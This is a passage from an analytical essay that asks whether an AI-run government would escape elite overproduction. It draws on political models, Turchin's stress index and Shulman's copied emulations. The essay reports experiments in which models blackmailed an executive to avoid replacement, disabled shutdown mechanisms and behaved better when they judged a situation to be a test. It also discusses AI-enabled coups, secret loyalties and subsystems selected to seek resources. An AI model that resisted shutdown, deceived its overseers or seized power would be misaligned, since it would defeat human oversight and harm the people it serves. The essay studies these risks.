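| D rebels | 0.368 | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.200 | 0.95 |
| C rebels | 0.329 | 0.171 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.90 |
| B rebels | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.85 |

At first only D was dissatisfied, but it had been putting in more than it took out, so its departure left less for B and C, and they left too. Rebellion then evens out power until cooperation benefits the factions again, and the cycle restarts. Lawson and Oak found this pattern for any number of factions above two. Moderate random disturbances made the timing irregular and sometimes changed the leader, while large ones prevented both lasting cooperation and coordinated collapse.

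The leader in the example could also have avoided the collapse by giving up 0.005 to keep D loyal, but instead loses 0.145. Fearon would ask why the leader made no such offer, and the reason is that the model's rules don't allow one. Lawson and Oak acknowledge that real rulers might limit their own power or crush the first rebels, and that their model includes neither option.

Lawson and Oak did consider factions that plan ahead. An aggressive faction cooperates only when it leads, while a passive one is willing to take turns, rather like a democratic party. Their payoffs describe the game of Chicken, although they call it a form of the prisoners' dilemma. A faction that faces an aggressive rival does better by giving way, whereas in a prisoners' dilemma it would do better by being aggressive too. Each faction therefore has a reason to convince the others that it will never yield, which raises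 Fearon's problem of bluffing again.

Lawson and Oak tested whether the model's behaviour survived changes in its assumptions, and they listed historical cases that resemble it, such as King John of England's concessions to his nobles after his brother Richard's expensive wars. They did not fit the model to data, and they admit that their examples are selective and could also support rival models.

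The second model, from *Circulation of Elites in an Adaptive Network Model* (Jochim and Bornholdt, 2025), represents an upper class of 10,000 people. Each person has a political view, and each link in the network gives one person power over another. The simulation repeatedly picks a random person and one of that person's superiors. If their views differ, the superior replaces the subordinate with a newcomer who shares the superior's view. If they agree, the superior gains another subordinate. Occasionally someone adopts an entirely new view, and new links form at random.

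A few people with many dependants keep one view dominant until they lose power, and then another can take over. Dominant views replace each other in rough cycles when new views are rare, but no view ever wins a majority when new views are common. Near the boundary between these two conditions, long periods of unity alternate with long periods of disunity. The views of the ten most powerful people tend to shift before those of everyone else, so a shift among them could serve as a warning of a wider one.

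In Jochim and Bornholdt's model, too, instability recurs while the number of people stays constant, because a newcomer replaces each person who loses his position. Jochim and Bornholdt mention elite overproduction only as a possible extension. They have not calibrated the model to any real elite, and the warning sign has been useful only in their own simulations. The people who lose their positions also vanish from the model, so they cannot form a counter-elite.

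In *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics*, Jochim and Bornholdt (2026) simplified the rules further. Their standard version has 2,500 people on a square grid, each with four neighbours. A person may adopt a neighbour's opinion, with a probability equal to the share of the whole population that holds it, but never one he has held before. In each round, one person also adopts a new opinion.

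In the model, one opinion dominates for a long time while new ones slowly wear it down, and then another quickly takes over. The number of people changing their minds rises roughly exponentially and falls roughly in a straight line. This happens even when the number of people doesn't grow, but turnover is unavoidable because the model doesn't let people return to opinions they used to hold. Once everybody has held the dominant opinion, it can only lose supporters. Real regimes do sometimes return, as the English monarchy did in 1660.

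Of the three models, this is the only one the researchers compared with statistics of unrest. They used counts of internal wars in China from 221 BC to 1929, deadly riots in the United States from 1780 to 2010, and disturbances in Europe. Violence clustered strongly in time in China and the United States but only weakly in Europe. In both countries the rise to a peak was close to exponential. The decline was roughly linear in China, as in the model, but an exponential curve fitted the American decline better.

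Jochim and Bornholdt compared only the shapes of the curves. They did not estimate how many years a round represents, and they note that violence and regime change are different things. Turchin would also expect clusters of violence, so this comparison can't show which explanation is right.

### Rivals and partners of elite overproduction

The three models show that elite conflict can recur without a surplus of aspirants, but they do not show that it has done so in any real country. None of them includes a government budget or a separate population of workers, so they cannot represent the combination of troubles that Goldstone and Turchin blame for state breakdown.

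Lawson and Oak's explanation is a rival to structural-demographic theory because the two make different predictions. Lawson and Oak predict that states are least stable when the leading faction is most powerful and can afford wars and great buildings, whereas structural-demographic theory predicts instability when the government is poor. Historians could compare the two using records of royal income, provided they included quiet reigns as well as revolts.

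Lachmann's theory also competes with Turchin's, at least on who should rebel. Lachmann would expect established elites to fight when another institution threatens their income, as the French judges did in 1648. Turchin would expect many of the leaders to be people without the positions they wanted. This difference is hard to check because Turchin's definition of an aspirant includes people who might lose their position. The Earl of Essex, who commanded Parliament's first army against Charles I, already belonged to the elite, but one could still describe him as an aspirant who wanted more influence at court. Counts of contenders and posts would be better evidence than biographies.

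Differences of principle, rather than elite overproduction, may explain particular wars, as religion may explain the English Civil War. But Hume's account of disappointed office-seekers shows how the two can combine. People divide over principle, and ambition makes the sides more extreme.

Fearon's argument is compatible with almost any account of why factions disagree, and the theory of elite overproduction is incomplete without something like it. A surplus of elites can explain why more people want power, but not why they fail to reach a settlement that would avoid a war.

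His reasoning also applies where a surplus is hard to find, as among the English nobility at the start of the Wars of the Roses. In October 1460 Parliament tried to divide the crown over time by letting Henry VI keep it for life and making the Duke of York his heir. The agreement disinherited Henry's son, and the queen's supporters rejected it. They killed York in battle before the end of the year.

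## Would an AI regime without status-seekers be stable?

The argument that an AI regime would escape elite overproduction has three premises:

1. AI officials would not want rank for its own sake.
2. Nobody else who could organize a revolt would be an aspirant.
3. Without aspirants, elite conflict cannot break the state.

If all three are true, rivals for its posts pose no threat to the regime, though an invasion or a failed power grid could still bring it down. The conclusion depends on all three premises. Even if officials had no vanity, a million people who wanted their jobs could still threaten the regime, and a government that nobody wanted to join could still split over something other than posts.

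### Rank for its own sake, and control as a means

A status-seeking minister minds being outranked even when the government does everything he wants. But a minister who wants office only to achieve something else, such as clean rivers, has no reason to mind if a colleague gets the job and achieves it just as well. Most human politicians probably have both motives, so theorists of elite overproduction have never had to separate them, but AI officials might have only one.

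AI officials could well lack the desire for rank. Humans probably inherited it from ancestors whose rank affected their chances of surviving and having children, and engineers have no obvious reason to build it into a system that collects taxes. But language models learn from text that people wrote, much of it about ambition and rivalry, so a model could pick up status-seeking behaviour that no designer intended.

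But control is useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would, without special precautions, resist being switched off and try to acquire more resources, because it can't win games while it is off and more computing power would help it win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that a few intermediate goals would help an intelligent system achieve nearly any final goal, such as staying in operation, keeping its final goals unchanged and acquiring resources.

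Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, tested Bostrom's argument in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by working out how a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would behave. He found that it would tend to preserve those desires and keep its options open, but found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. This weakens the argument for agents with arbitrary goals more than for AI officials. The goals of a system that runs a country require budgets, police and electricity, so the argument looks fairly strong in their case.

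An official with no interest in rank will resist removal if

(q − r) × V > c

where V is the value it places on its goal, q is the chance of achieving the goal if it stays, r is the chance if a successor takes over, and c is the expected cost of resisting. Suppose V is 100 and c is 5, and the system that runs the hospitals puts q at 0.9 and r at 0.7. Staying is worth 20, so it resists. If the successor is just as capable and has the same goal, r is also 0.9, and the gain from staying is zero. A status-seeker would have a further reason to stay, the value of holding the post itself, and no successor could remove that reason by doing the job well.

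Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an experiment in 2025 that comes close to testing this. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. Each model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. In another, some models still tried blackmail even though the emails made clear that the replacement would have the same goal.

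Purely instrumental reasoning would not predict the second result. The models may have had some tendency to protect their own operation, or they may have imitated the many stories in which a threatened machine fights back. Neither is quite the same as wanting rank, since nobody offered them a higher post. Lynch and colleagues designed the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way out, and they knew of no such case in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test.

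Palisade Research, a non-profit, found resistance that had more to do with the task. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when told not to interfere with it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind tried a similar test and found that the resistance disappeared once they clearly told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. This suggests that the models they tested were mainly trying to complete an assignment.

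These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may behave differently. Still, the experiments show that a system can resist removal without any sign of seeking a higher rank.

### Officials restored from a saved copy

The best argument that an AI regime could remove the instrumental motive too comes from Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. An emulation, in his sense, is a software model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to do that person's work. Nobody has built one, but much of the argument applies to any AI system that its owners can copy, save and restore. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the aims they share. A ruler could staff a government with one as follows:

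- Find someone who is good at the work and whose emulation would accept deletion as long as other copies carried on. Shulman thinks such people exist. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere.
- Test copies of the emulation in staged situations, and inspect the software directly, until their loyalties are clear.
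- Save the emulation in that state and run as many copies as the army, the police and the civil service need.
- Delete each copy after a short period of work and start a fresh one from the saved state, before experience can change its values.

This arrangement works even if the human original was vain. An official that lasts a day can't build a following, and its successor has exactly the same goals, so q equals r and it gains nothing by resisting. The number of officials depends only on how many copies the ruler chooses to run. Shulman imagines one official for every other resident, which would allow extremely detailed surveillance. He says the method could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

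Shulman also gives a reason why such governments might spread. An employer could save a worker's state when it is most alert, run a copy for each short task and then delete that copy, which might multiply output several times. Workers who objected to deletion would cost more for the same output. A country that banned the practice might fall behind economically and then militarily, so governments would face pressure to allow it.

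Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman took the argument further in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. They conclude that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue fixed goals competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Founders of human institutions die, and later generations reinterpret what they wrote. But a digital record of the founders' values need not change, because computers can detect and repair errors in stored data and keep copies in many places. An institution could also store AI systems that understood those values and consult them whenever the meaning of a rule was in dispute.

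Their conclusion is about what is feasible, and it depends on two large conditions. Engineers must know how to give AI systems the goals they intend, and the institution must be strong enough that no outside power can defeat it. A regime that met both conditions would already have solved most of the problem of elite conflict. It would be less secure if engineers had only roughly succeeded in giving the systems the intended goals.

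Learning is one source of instability. A civil service that resets every day still has to deal with new laws and unfamiliar events. Shulman proposes saving a copy after it has learned what it needs and using it as the next template. But each new template is another chance for values to change unnoticed. If each update has a 1 percent chance of introducing a harmful change that the tests miss, the chance of at least one in a hundred updates is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Keeping the old templates and comparing them with the new ones would reduce the risk.

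The loyalty tests could also mislead. Shulman's method includes staged situations, and Claude Opus 4 behaved much better when it wrote that a situation was staged. Inspecting the software directly would help only if the inspectors could interpret what they found.

Identical officials also share their weaknesses. In a human army, an argument that persuades one colonel may fail with the next. Anything that turned one copy against the regime could turn every copy in the same circumstances, so a plot that would have involved a few human officers could involve the whole army at once.

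Somebody must also choose the template. This power is as scarce as a throne and more valuable, because its holder determines the loyalties of every official. If a human chooses, other humans have a reason to compete for the role. An AI system in that role has a reason to resist any successor that would pick a template with different goals.

The Mamluks of Egypt are a partial parallel, since the regime controlled their numbers by deciding how many slaves to buy. Leading Mamluks still deposed or killed many sultans. Baybars, one of the most successful sultans, came to power in 1260 after helping to murder his predecessor, Qutuz. Controlling the number of elites may have helped preserve the regime, but it did not end the competition to become sultan.

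### People who could no longer hold office

Even if AI officials were perfectly loyal, the human population would still be outside the government. The ministers, generals and senior civil servants who lost their posts would fit the theory's definition of aspirants, and so would the students who had hoped to succeed them.

The people who do the work of government need not be the ones who rule. James Burnham predicted in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) that managers would replace capitalists as the ruling class, and the Stone Center (2025), an inequality research centre in New York, traces similar ideas through a long line of later writers. According to Internazionale's *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), managers instead became capitalists themselves. The economist Branko Milanović calls the result homoploutia, meaning that the same people are rich in both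 wages and income from capital. About 3 percent of people in the United States are in the top tenth for both, compared with less than 1 percent in Mexico, where the rich mostly don't live on salaries.

A homoploutic family is hard to ruin because its savings protect it if someone loses a job, and its salaries protect it if the stock market falls. In 2022 such Americans received about $20,500 each from capital alone, or more than $80,000 for a family of four. But this class has also justified its wealth by its degrees and professional success. According to Internazionale, the message to everyone else was that the rich had studied hard and made themselves useful, and that others could do the same. Some people could, though the route was narrow and expensive.

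Chinese candidates who failed the civil service examination had a similar reason to keep studying. An AI regime that needed no human professionals would close the professional route to elite status after many families had already spent heavily on it. The legal scholar Daniel Markovits estimates that the extra amount the richest American parents invest in a child, compared with middle-class parents, is equivalent to an inheritance of $10 million.

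HuffPost's *Branko Milanovic, economista* reports an interview in which Milanović said that replacing human labour with AI and robots would end capitalism. Homoploutic families, which are rich in both capital and labour income, would keep their capital unless the regime confiscated it, but they would lose their salaries and much of their claim to deserve that capital.

In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, Turchin expects trouble from highly educated people. Earlier technologies mostly threatened workers without degrees. Because these workers lacked leaders and organization, they could do little more than vote for populists such as Donald Trump. AI threatens people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and contacts to organize. He calls the overproduction of such people the main force behind revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring of 2011. That claim is hard to reconcile with the rest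 of his theory, in which elite competition is only one of three pressures that must coincide.

Researchers disagree about whether AI is already creating disappointed graduates. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the case for expecting it to. AI systems keep improving and gaining access to tools such as search engines and other software, and some observers take recent tests on complex professional tasks as a sign that they will soon do the full range of white-collar work. In Business Today's *US labour market is becoming a two tier economy*, the columnist Rana Foroohar cites a Census Bureau paper of September 2026, which estimates that graduates entering fields highly exposed to AI could be five percentage points less likely to find initial employment and earn 13 percent less than those entering less exposed fields.

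The evidence in Social Europe's *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* is more mixed. American payroll data show signs of a hiring slowdown for young workers in exposed occupations, but some researchers blame working from home, which makes it harder to train new staff. In Denmark, early-career employment has fallen in exposed occupations, but the firms that adopted AI chatbots did not drive the fall. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the fall to be concentrated in those firms. Entry-level employment in Australia has mostly held up.

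In the United States, the workers most exposed to AI have median pay of $97,000, compared with $46,000 in the least exposed occupations, according to Fortune (2026). Analysts at an investment bank think affluent Americans may be safer than this exposure suggests, because they own shares. Household wealth rose by about $21 trillion in the two years to early 2026, and direct shareholdings accounted for half of the increase. But shares protect a fifty-year-old lawyer better than they protect her daughter, who has a new law degree and probably owns few. Under structural-demographic theory, the daughter is more likely to rebel, because the theory emphasizes people who cannot get a position.

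None of this is evidence about political office, because these graduates live under human governments and most of them never planned to become ministers. China's abolition of its civil service examination is a closer precedent, which suggests that an AI regime would be in most danger soon after it closed government careers. The regime could reduce the danger by letting serving officials retire and giving students several years' notice.

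### Whether excluded people could organize

Displaced professionals might also find it hard to act together. In the Noema interview *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*, the economist David Autor argues that AI's effects will be spread much more widely than those of Chinese imports, which closed factories in particular American towns that made furniture, clothing or toys. He likens them to the loss of millions of clerical jobs, which never became known as a "clerical shock" because there is no clerical capital of America. Scattered office workers lack the obvious meeting place that laid-off factory workers have in a shared town, though graduates do have professional associations and the internet.

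AI tools could also make educated leaders less necessary. In an experiment described in Social Europe, nearly 1,200 adults worked on a business problem, and access to AI closed about three quarters of the gap between more and less educated people. If this extends to politics, a farmer with a good AI model could write a rebellion's manifesto and keep its accounts, work that once required a failed scholar. The people able to organize a revolt would then far outnumber the educated class, and the regime would have to satisfy or watch nearly everyone. An AI regime would presumably try to control the tools.

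An AI regime's greatest advantage would be needing fewer human collaborators. Human rulers depend on soldiers, police officers and clerks, any of whom can refuse to obey, as the soldiers in Wuchang did in 1911. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI systems could do much of this work, so a leader would need the consent of fewer people.

Bai and Jia's condition for joining a revolution can show what difference this makes. In the earlier example, entering the elite was worth 100 to an aspirant, his chance of entering was 10 percent under the existing regime and 20 percent after a revolution, and joining the revolution meant a loss of 8. If an AI regime cuts his present chance to zero, his gain from joining is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10, where 0.5 reflects how many others take part and how easily they can organize. The gain exceeds the loss, so he rebels. If surveillance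 lowers the 0.5 to 0.1, the gain is only 2, so he stays at home even though he has more to be angry about than before.

The premise that nobody capable of organizing a revolt would be an aspirant is therefore probably false, at least for the first generation. The regime might be protected almost as well if aspirants existed but couldn't organize. That stability would depend on force, and it would last only as long as the regime controlled the systems that do the policing.

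*AI-Enabled Coups* also describes a danger that the theory of elite overproduction is badly suited to measuring. A leader could deploy AI systems that are loyal to him personally, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the state, or a small group could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. In each case, a few people might seize power without recruiting many supporters. Davidson and colleagues present this as a possibility, and nobody has yet done it. But if three engineers with the right access could do what once took several regiments, the number of disappointed people would matter much less than who they were.

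### Breakdown without aspirants

An elite can split even when none of its members lacks a position. The French judges who led the revolt of 1648 already held secure offices. Turchin could call them aspirants because they feared losing part of what they had, but then the premise that elites split only when they contain aspirants is nearly empty, since almost everyone in a serious conflict fears losing something. If "aspirant" means a person who wants a position and can't get one, the premise is false for human governments. AI subsystems with different tasks might also divide without a shortage of posts.

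Even a very united government can fall if it risks its existence in a war. Shulman suggests that superorganisms might be more willing than ordinary people to fight a devastating war. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other completely but lose 90 percent of its own population to retaliation. This would be a disaster for ordinary individuals, who would each face a 90 percent chance of dying. A superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies, so its members would see these losses as much like everyday deletion.

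### The stress index under AI rule

Elite mobilization potential, the part of the stress index that concerns elites, is

EMP = (1/ε) × E/(sN)

or the number of elites (E) per government post (sN), divided by relative elite income (ε). Turchin counts government employees as the posts, which works because all the employees are human. Under AI rule, an analyst would have to decide whether to count posts that only machines can hold. She would also have to decide whether E means rich people, as in most of Turchin's calculations, or people who want office.

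The argument about AI rule concerns human aspirants and the posts open to them. The table below counts only these and keeps elite income constant. Before AI rule, there are 100 units each of aspirants and posts, and EMP is 1.

| Situation | Aspirants | Posts open to humans | EMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody aspires, but posts remain | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Aspirants and posts both fall by nine tenths | 10 | 10 | 1 |
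| People still aspire, and a tenth of posts remain | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| People still aspire, and a hundredth of posts remain | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| People still aspire, and no posts remain | 100 | 0 | Grows without limit |
| Nobody aspires, and no posts remain | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

If the analyst also counted posts held by machines, a regime that doubled the number of officials would halve EMP, even if no human could hold office. The formula can therefore support either conclusion about AI rule, depending on which posts she counts.

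The extreme values of the index come from dividing contenders by posts and are not historical evidence, and no value marks the point of collapse. British women could not sit in Parliament until 1918. If all of them had counted as aspirants, the ratio would have been infinite for centuries, but for most of that time few women organized against the rule. When the suffragettes did, some broke windows and set fire to buildings, but the state survived. A complete lack of posts evidently causes little trouble as long as most of the people excluded do not expect to hold one.

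The rest of the index gives equally strange results. Because its terms are multiplied together, an EMP of zero means no political stress at all, even in a famine. An AI regime that owned enough machinery to fund itself might have no debt, which would also make the index zero. If that regime also left no posts for human aspirants, the index would be zero multiplied by infinity, which is undefined.

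Turchin's equation for social mobility breaks down too. Suppose AI drives the relative wage down to 0.01. With the values he used for the nineteenth century, the elite share of the population would rise by

0.002 × (1 − 0.01)/0.01 = 0.198 a year

and everyone would belong to the elite within about five years. In the economies he modelled, cheap labour allowed some commoners to become rich employers. When machines do the work, low wages don't help a commoner who owns no machines.

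The formula for EMP also lacks two things that matter a great deal here, people's ambition and the state's power to suppress them. Turchin does allow for coercion elsewhere. His equation for real wages contains a variable, C, that stands for either culture or coercion. A rough version of EMP with both missing elements would be

EMP′ = (1/ε) × αE/(sN) × 1/R

where E counts the people capable of seeking office, α is the share of them who want it enough to act, and R is the state's power to suppress them.

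If the posts open to humans fall by 99 percent and nothing else changes, EMP′ rises a hundredfold. If α also falls to a tenth of its former value and R rises tenfold, the pressure returns to its original level. If α falls only by half and R still rises tenfold, the pressure is five times its original level. Nobody knows the right numbers for an AI regime, but α would probably fall slowly. People who were 25 when the regime began would be 65 forty years later, and their children would have grown up without expecting to govern. R could rise or fall much faster, since it depends on how well the regime's police and military systems work. The early years would be especially dangerous if the regime dismissed its human officials and soldiers before those systems were reliable.

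## Would an AI regime of competing subsystems repeat the pattern?

An AI regime might not act as a single body. Suppose one system runs a country's hospitals, another its flood defences and a third its police, and each controls some of the government's computers. Even if none of them pursues rank, each could benefit from more computing power, more authority over the others and more influence over the systems that will eventually replace it. They can't all have as much of these as they could use, and their rivalry might break the regime much as a surplus of elites is supposed to break a human state.

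### The five links among subsystems

Each link in the theory has a rough counterpart among subsystems:

| Link | Human elites | Subsystems |
|---|---|---|
| Contenders multiply | Families grow and commoners get rich | Subsystems run more copies, or split into versions with different aims |
| Positions do not keep pace | There is only one throne | One system has the final say on the budget, and one controls the next training run |
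| The excluded are aggrieved | Losers resent their failure | A subsystem that loses can do less of its task |
| They organize and recruit | Counter-elites look for followers among the discontented | Subsystems with compatible aims pool their resources, or run more copies |
| The state can't buy them off or suppress them | The treasury is empty | The central system has no spare computing power, or has lost control of the hardware |

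A training run produces a new generation of AI systems and shapes their goals. Control of the next run, like the choice of a template for copied officials, is probably the scarcest position.

The analogy is weakest on the number of contenders. In the worked example of Turchin's equations, the elite's share of the population took twenty years to double. A subsystem that doubled its copies every hour would have about a thousand times as many after ten hours, given enough hardware. But the copies need not compete with each other. If a thousand copies of the hospital system have exactly the same goal and one gains control of the budget, the other 999 lose nothing. Three subsystems with a thousand copies each are therefore three contenders, and two of them lose. If each subsystem split into ten versions with different aims, there would be thirty contenders and 29 losers, with no more copies than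 before.

So a lot depends on whether copies stay alike. Shulman proposed ensuring this by repeatedly replacing them from a saved state. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that copies adapt to the different tasks they are assigned, and that what they have learned may be hard to merge into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. A regime might therefore have to choose between officials who are alike but mediocre and specialists whose values may diverge.

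Hanson was writing about emulations of human brains, in which values and skills may be hard to separate. The choice would be easier for a regime whose engineers could update a system's knowledge without changing its goals. Nobody knows whether that would be possible with the systems that ran a country.

The regime could also retire some of the contenders, which would be much easier than getting rid of noblemen, provided the contenders didn't resist. Creating posts is easy too, but it eases competition only below the top. For example, a central system could set up a hundred budget committees, but each would control about a hundredth of the money, and one system would still decide the total.

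Another difference makes breakdown easier. Human counter-elites need a discontented public because they can't fight alone, but a subsystem with enough hardware can run its own followers. Popular hardship, one of the three troubles that the theory says must coincide, would then be unnecessary, so an AI regime could break down even while its human population was well fed.

### How selection could produce ambition

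Subsystems might come to act ambitiously even if nobody designed them to and none of them wants to expand. Suppose each subsystem forecasts how much computing power it will need next month, and the regime runs more copies of those whose forecasts have grown. Some versions overestimate slightly because of an accident in their training. The regime gives them more computers and runs more copies of them, and later versions inherit the tendency to overestimate. The government gradually fills with systems that ask for more computing power than they need.

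In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) takes three conditions for this kind of selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these requires genes, and Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it.

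Even a small advantage adds up. If a type starts with a share p₀ of all copies and grows faster than the rest by a fraction s each period, its share p after t periods follows

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × (1 + s)ᵗ

A type that starts at 1 percent reaches 50 percent when (1 + s)ᵗ equals 99:

| Growth advantage per period | Periods from 1% to 50% | If a period is one day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 4,600 | 12.6 years |
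| 1% | about 460 | 15 months |
| 10% | about 48 | 7 weeks |

The growth is hard to notice at first. With a 1 percent advantage, the ambitious type makes up only about 9 percent of the total after 230 periods, which is half the time it needs to reach a majority. After about 690 more periods, it makes up 99 percent.

The calculation assumes that the difference survives copying and that the regime rewards subsystems for the resources they gain. A regime could change either condition. If it restored the original mix of systems every 100 periods, the ambitious type would never exceed 2.7 percent. If auditors retired an extra 1 percent of the ambitious systems each period, they would cancel the type's advantage almost exactly. But they would have to recognize those systems, and an audit that catches only crude exaggeration favours systems that exaggerate subtly. The regime could also allocate copies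 according to patients' health instead of the hospital system's size. Ambition would then spread only where it helped patients, as long as subsystems couldn't manipulate the health statistics.

Hendrycks expects selection to be strong because companies and armies compete, and those that accept weaker limits on their AI systems will tend to win. He concedes that unprecedented coordination could stop this. Within one country, a regime that controlled all copying could choose which systems multiply, as a cattle breeder chooses which animals reproduce. Hendrycks's argument applies better to a regime that lets subsystems decide how many copies to run, or one that has to keep up with foreign rivals.

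A simulation in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (2026) shows how social standing can reinforce itself among very simple agents. Each agent's standing is a number. Agents with higher numbers lead joint activities more often, and leading brings them greater returns and raises their standing further. But the simulation's rules link leadership to reward, so the resulting hierarchy is not evidence that real systems would develop one.

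*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes had language models play a repeated game where cooperating helped the group but left the individual worse off. Successful strategies passed to the next generation. Groups of Claude agents cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout, while cooperation among GPT-4 agents started at around 70 percent and declined. Gemini agents often cooperated less than 60 percent of the time. The same selection pressure led to different results depending on the model, which suggests that a regime's choice of starting model would matter a great deal. The experiment used models from 2024 and covered few generations, so it can't show whether the differences would last for hundreds of generations.

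### Why rivals without vanity might still fight

Removing status-seeking removes resentment over rank, but it leaves other causes of faction, the simplest of which is a difference of goals. If the government has 100 units of computing power, but its hospital system could use 70 and its flood system could use 60, at least one must do less than it could. The two systems would be factions of interest in Hume's sense, without the affection or principle that often accompanies such factions.

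Such rivals could still divide the computers 54 to 46 without fighting. But Fearon's explanation of why rivals sometimes fight doesn't depend on vanity. One of the problems he identified, sudden shifts in strength, could be much worse among machines. A human faction usually takes years to raise an army, which leaves time to compensate the side that is growing weaker. A subsystem that won control of a training run might change the balance of power in days.

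In the earlier example of Fearon's model, the rising side could offer only a year's income, which was a tenth of the prize, and a rise in its chance of winning from 0.6 to about 0.68 was enough to cause a war. If the shift took a day and a day's income was only a thousandth of the prize, a rise to about 0.601 would be enough. This result is extreme because the model assumes the stronger side will later take everything it can. A subsystem with no use for the extra resources might not take them.

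Control of a training run is also hard to divide. Two subsystems could each train a successor on half the computers, but both successors would probably be weaker than one trained on all of them. They could train one successor to pursue a mixture of their goals, which might work if they could check the result. They could also take turns, but the subsystem that went first would shape the systems that had to honour the agreement, so its rival would have little reason to expect a turn.

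Subsystems would not necessarily reach this point. A regime could give control of training to people, or to a system with no task of its own. The danger is greatest if the subsystems that compete for resources also set their successors' goals.

### Shared goals, readable code and binding promises

Optimists can reply that engineers could remove these causes of conflict. Human politicians can't share a single set of goals, read each other's minds or make promises that are physically impossible to break, but software might be able to do all three.

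Shared goals would help a lot. Suppose the hospital and flood systems both aim only to save lives and need the same generators. The flood system expects to save 300 people with them, and the hospital system 200. Neither gains by exaggerating, so they can report honestly and send the generators to the flood defences. With separate goals, both would have a reason to inflate their figures.

Even so, systems with the same goal can work badly together. Hanson notes that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", and Hammond and colleagues distinguish such miscoordination from conflict between systems with different goals. Two systems might both send the generators to the flood defences and leave the hospitals with none. But correcting this administrative failure would serve the goal they share, so it is unlikely to lead to civil war.

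Confirming that subsystems share goals is harder, because a subsystem with different goals has every reason to hide them. Readable code should help. In theory, one program can inspect another's code and cooperate only if it finds that the other will cooperate too, but Hammond and colleagues report that this idea has no practical applications yet. A large AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers, and reading them does not by itself reveal what the model will do.

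Subsystems could also run copies of each other in simulated disputes before making an agreement. This would work only if the copies behaved the same way in a simulation as in a real dispute. Claude Opus 4 behaved better in situations that appeared to be tests, which is a reason to doubt that the copies would.

Close copies have another way to cooperate. If two identical systems face the same choice, each can reason that if it cooperates, the other probably will too. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, but a regime could build systems that use it. It becomes less convincing as the systems specialize, since a hospital system and a police system may respond differently to the same choice.

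Binding commitments could solve the problem of taking turns. The two subsystems could hand the computers to a simple program that neither can alter, which would give each a training run in turn. But binding commitments make threats credible as well as promises. The police system could irrevocably commit itself to cutting off the flood system's electricity unless it received more computers, while the flood system irrevocably committed itself to refusing. Neither could then back down, and the flood defences would fail. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were dead. It made the threat more credible, but it would also have made a false alarm harder to correct.

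Shulman suggested a more flexible arrangement for two governments that distrust each other, which could also apply to two subsystems. The two sides would form inspection teams with copies from each side and run them inside an open program that protects them from tampering. The inspectors could send only short public messages, which would make it hard to hide codes in them, and any inspector could raise the alarm. The program would regularly reset the inspectors to a saved state so that they couldn't take secrets back to their own side.

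Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes giving one AI system the goal of enforcing a constitution and the power to do so, with the original version kept as a check. Such an enforcer, which rival factions in a weak state lack, could hold subsystems to their agreements.

Both proposals require hardware that no subsystem can take over. If inspectors can report a violation but nobody can stop the violator, the report may come too late. Control over an enforcer that can stop anyone, however, becomes the most valuable position in the regime. The proposals are most convincing for a regime that adopts them while it is still united and keeps the hardware under separate guard. They would be much harder to introduce after one subsystem had grown strong enough to refuse.

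### Experiments with groups of agents

Nobody has tested any of this in a government, but researchers have run experiments on how groups of language-model agents behave. Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, which are much weaker than current ones.

AI agents can become rivals without wanting status. In an experiment called GovSim, which Hammond and colleagues describe, agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Each agent gained by taking more, but the group lost everything if they took too much. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of runs. In another experiment, agents ran eight imaginary countries, and all five models tested escalated conflicts to some extent, even when they started from neutral conditions and had peaceful options.

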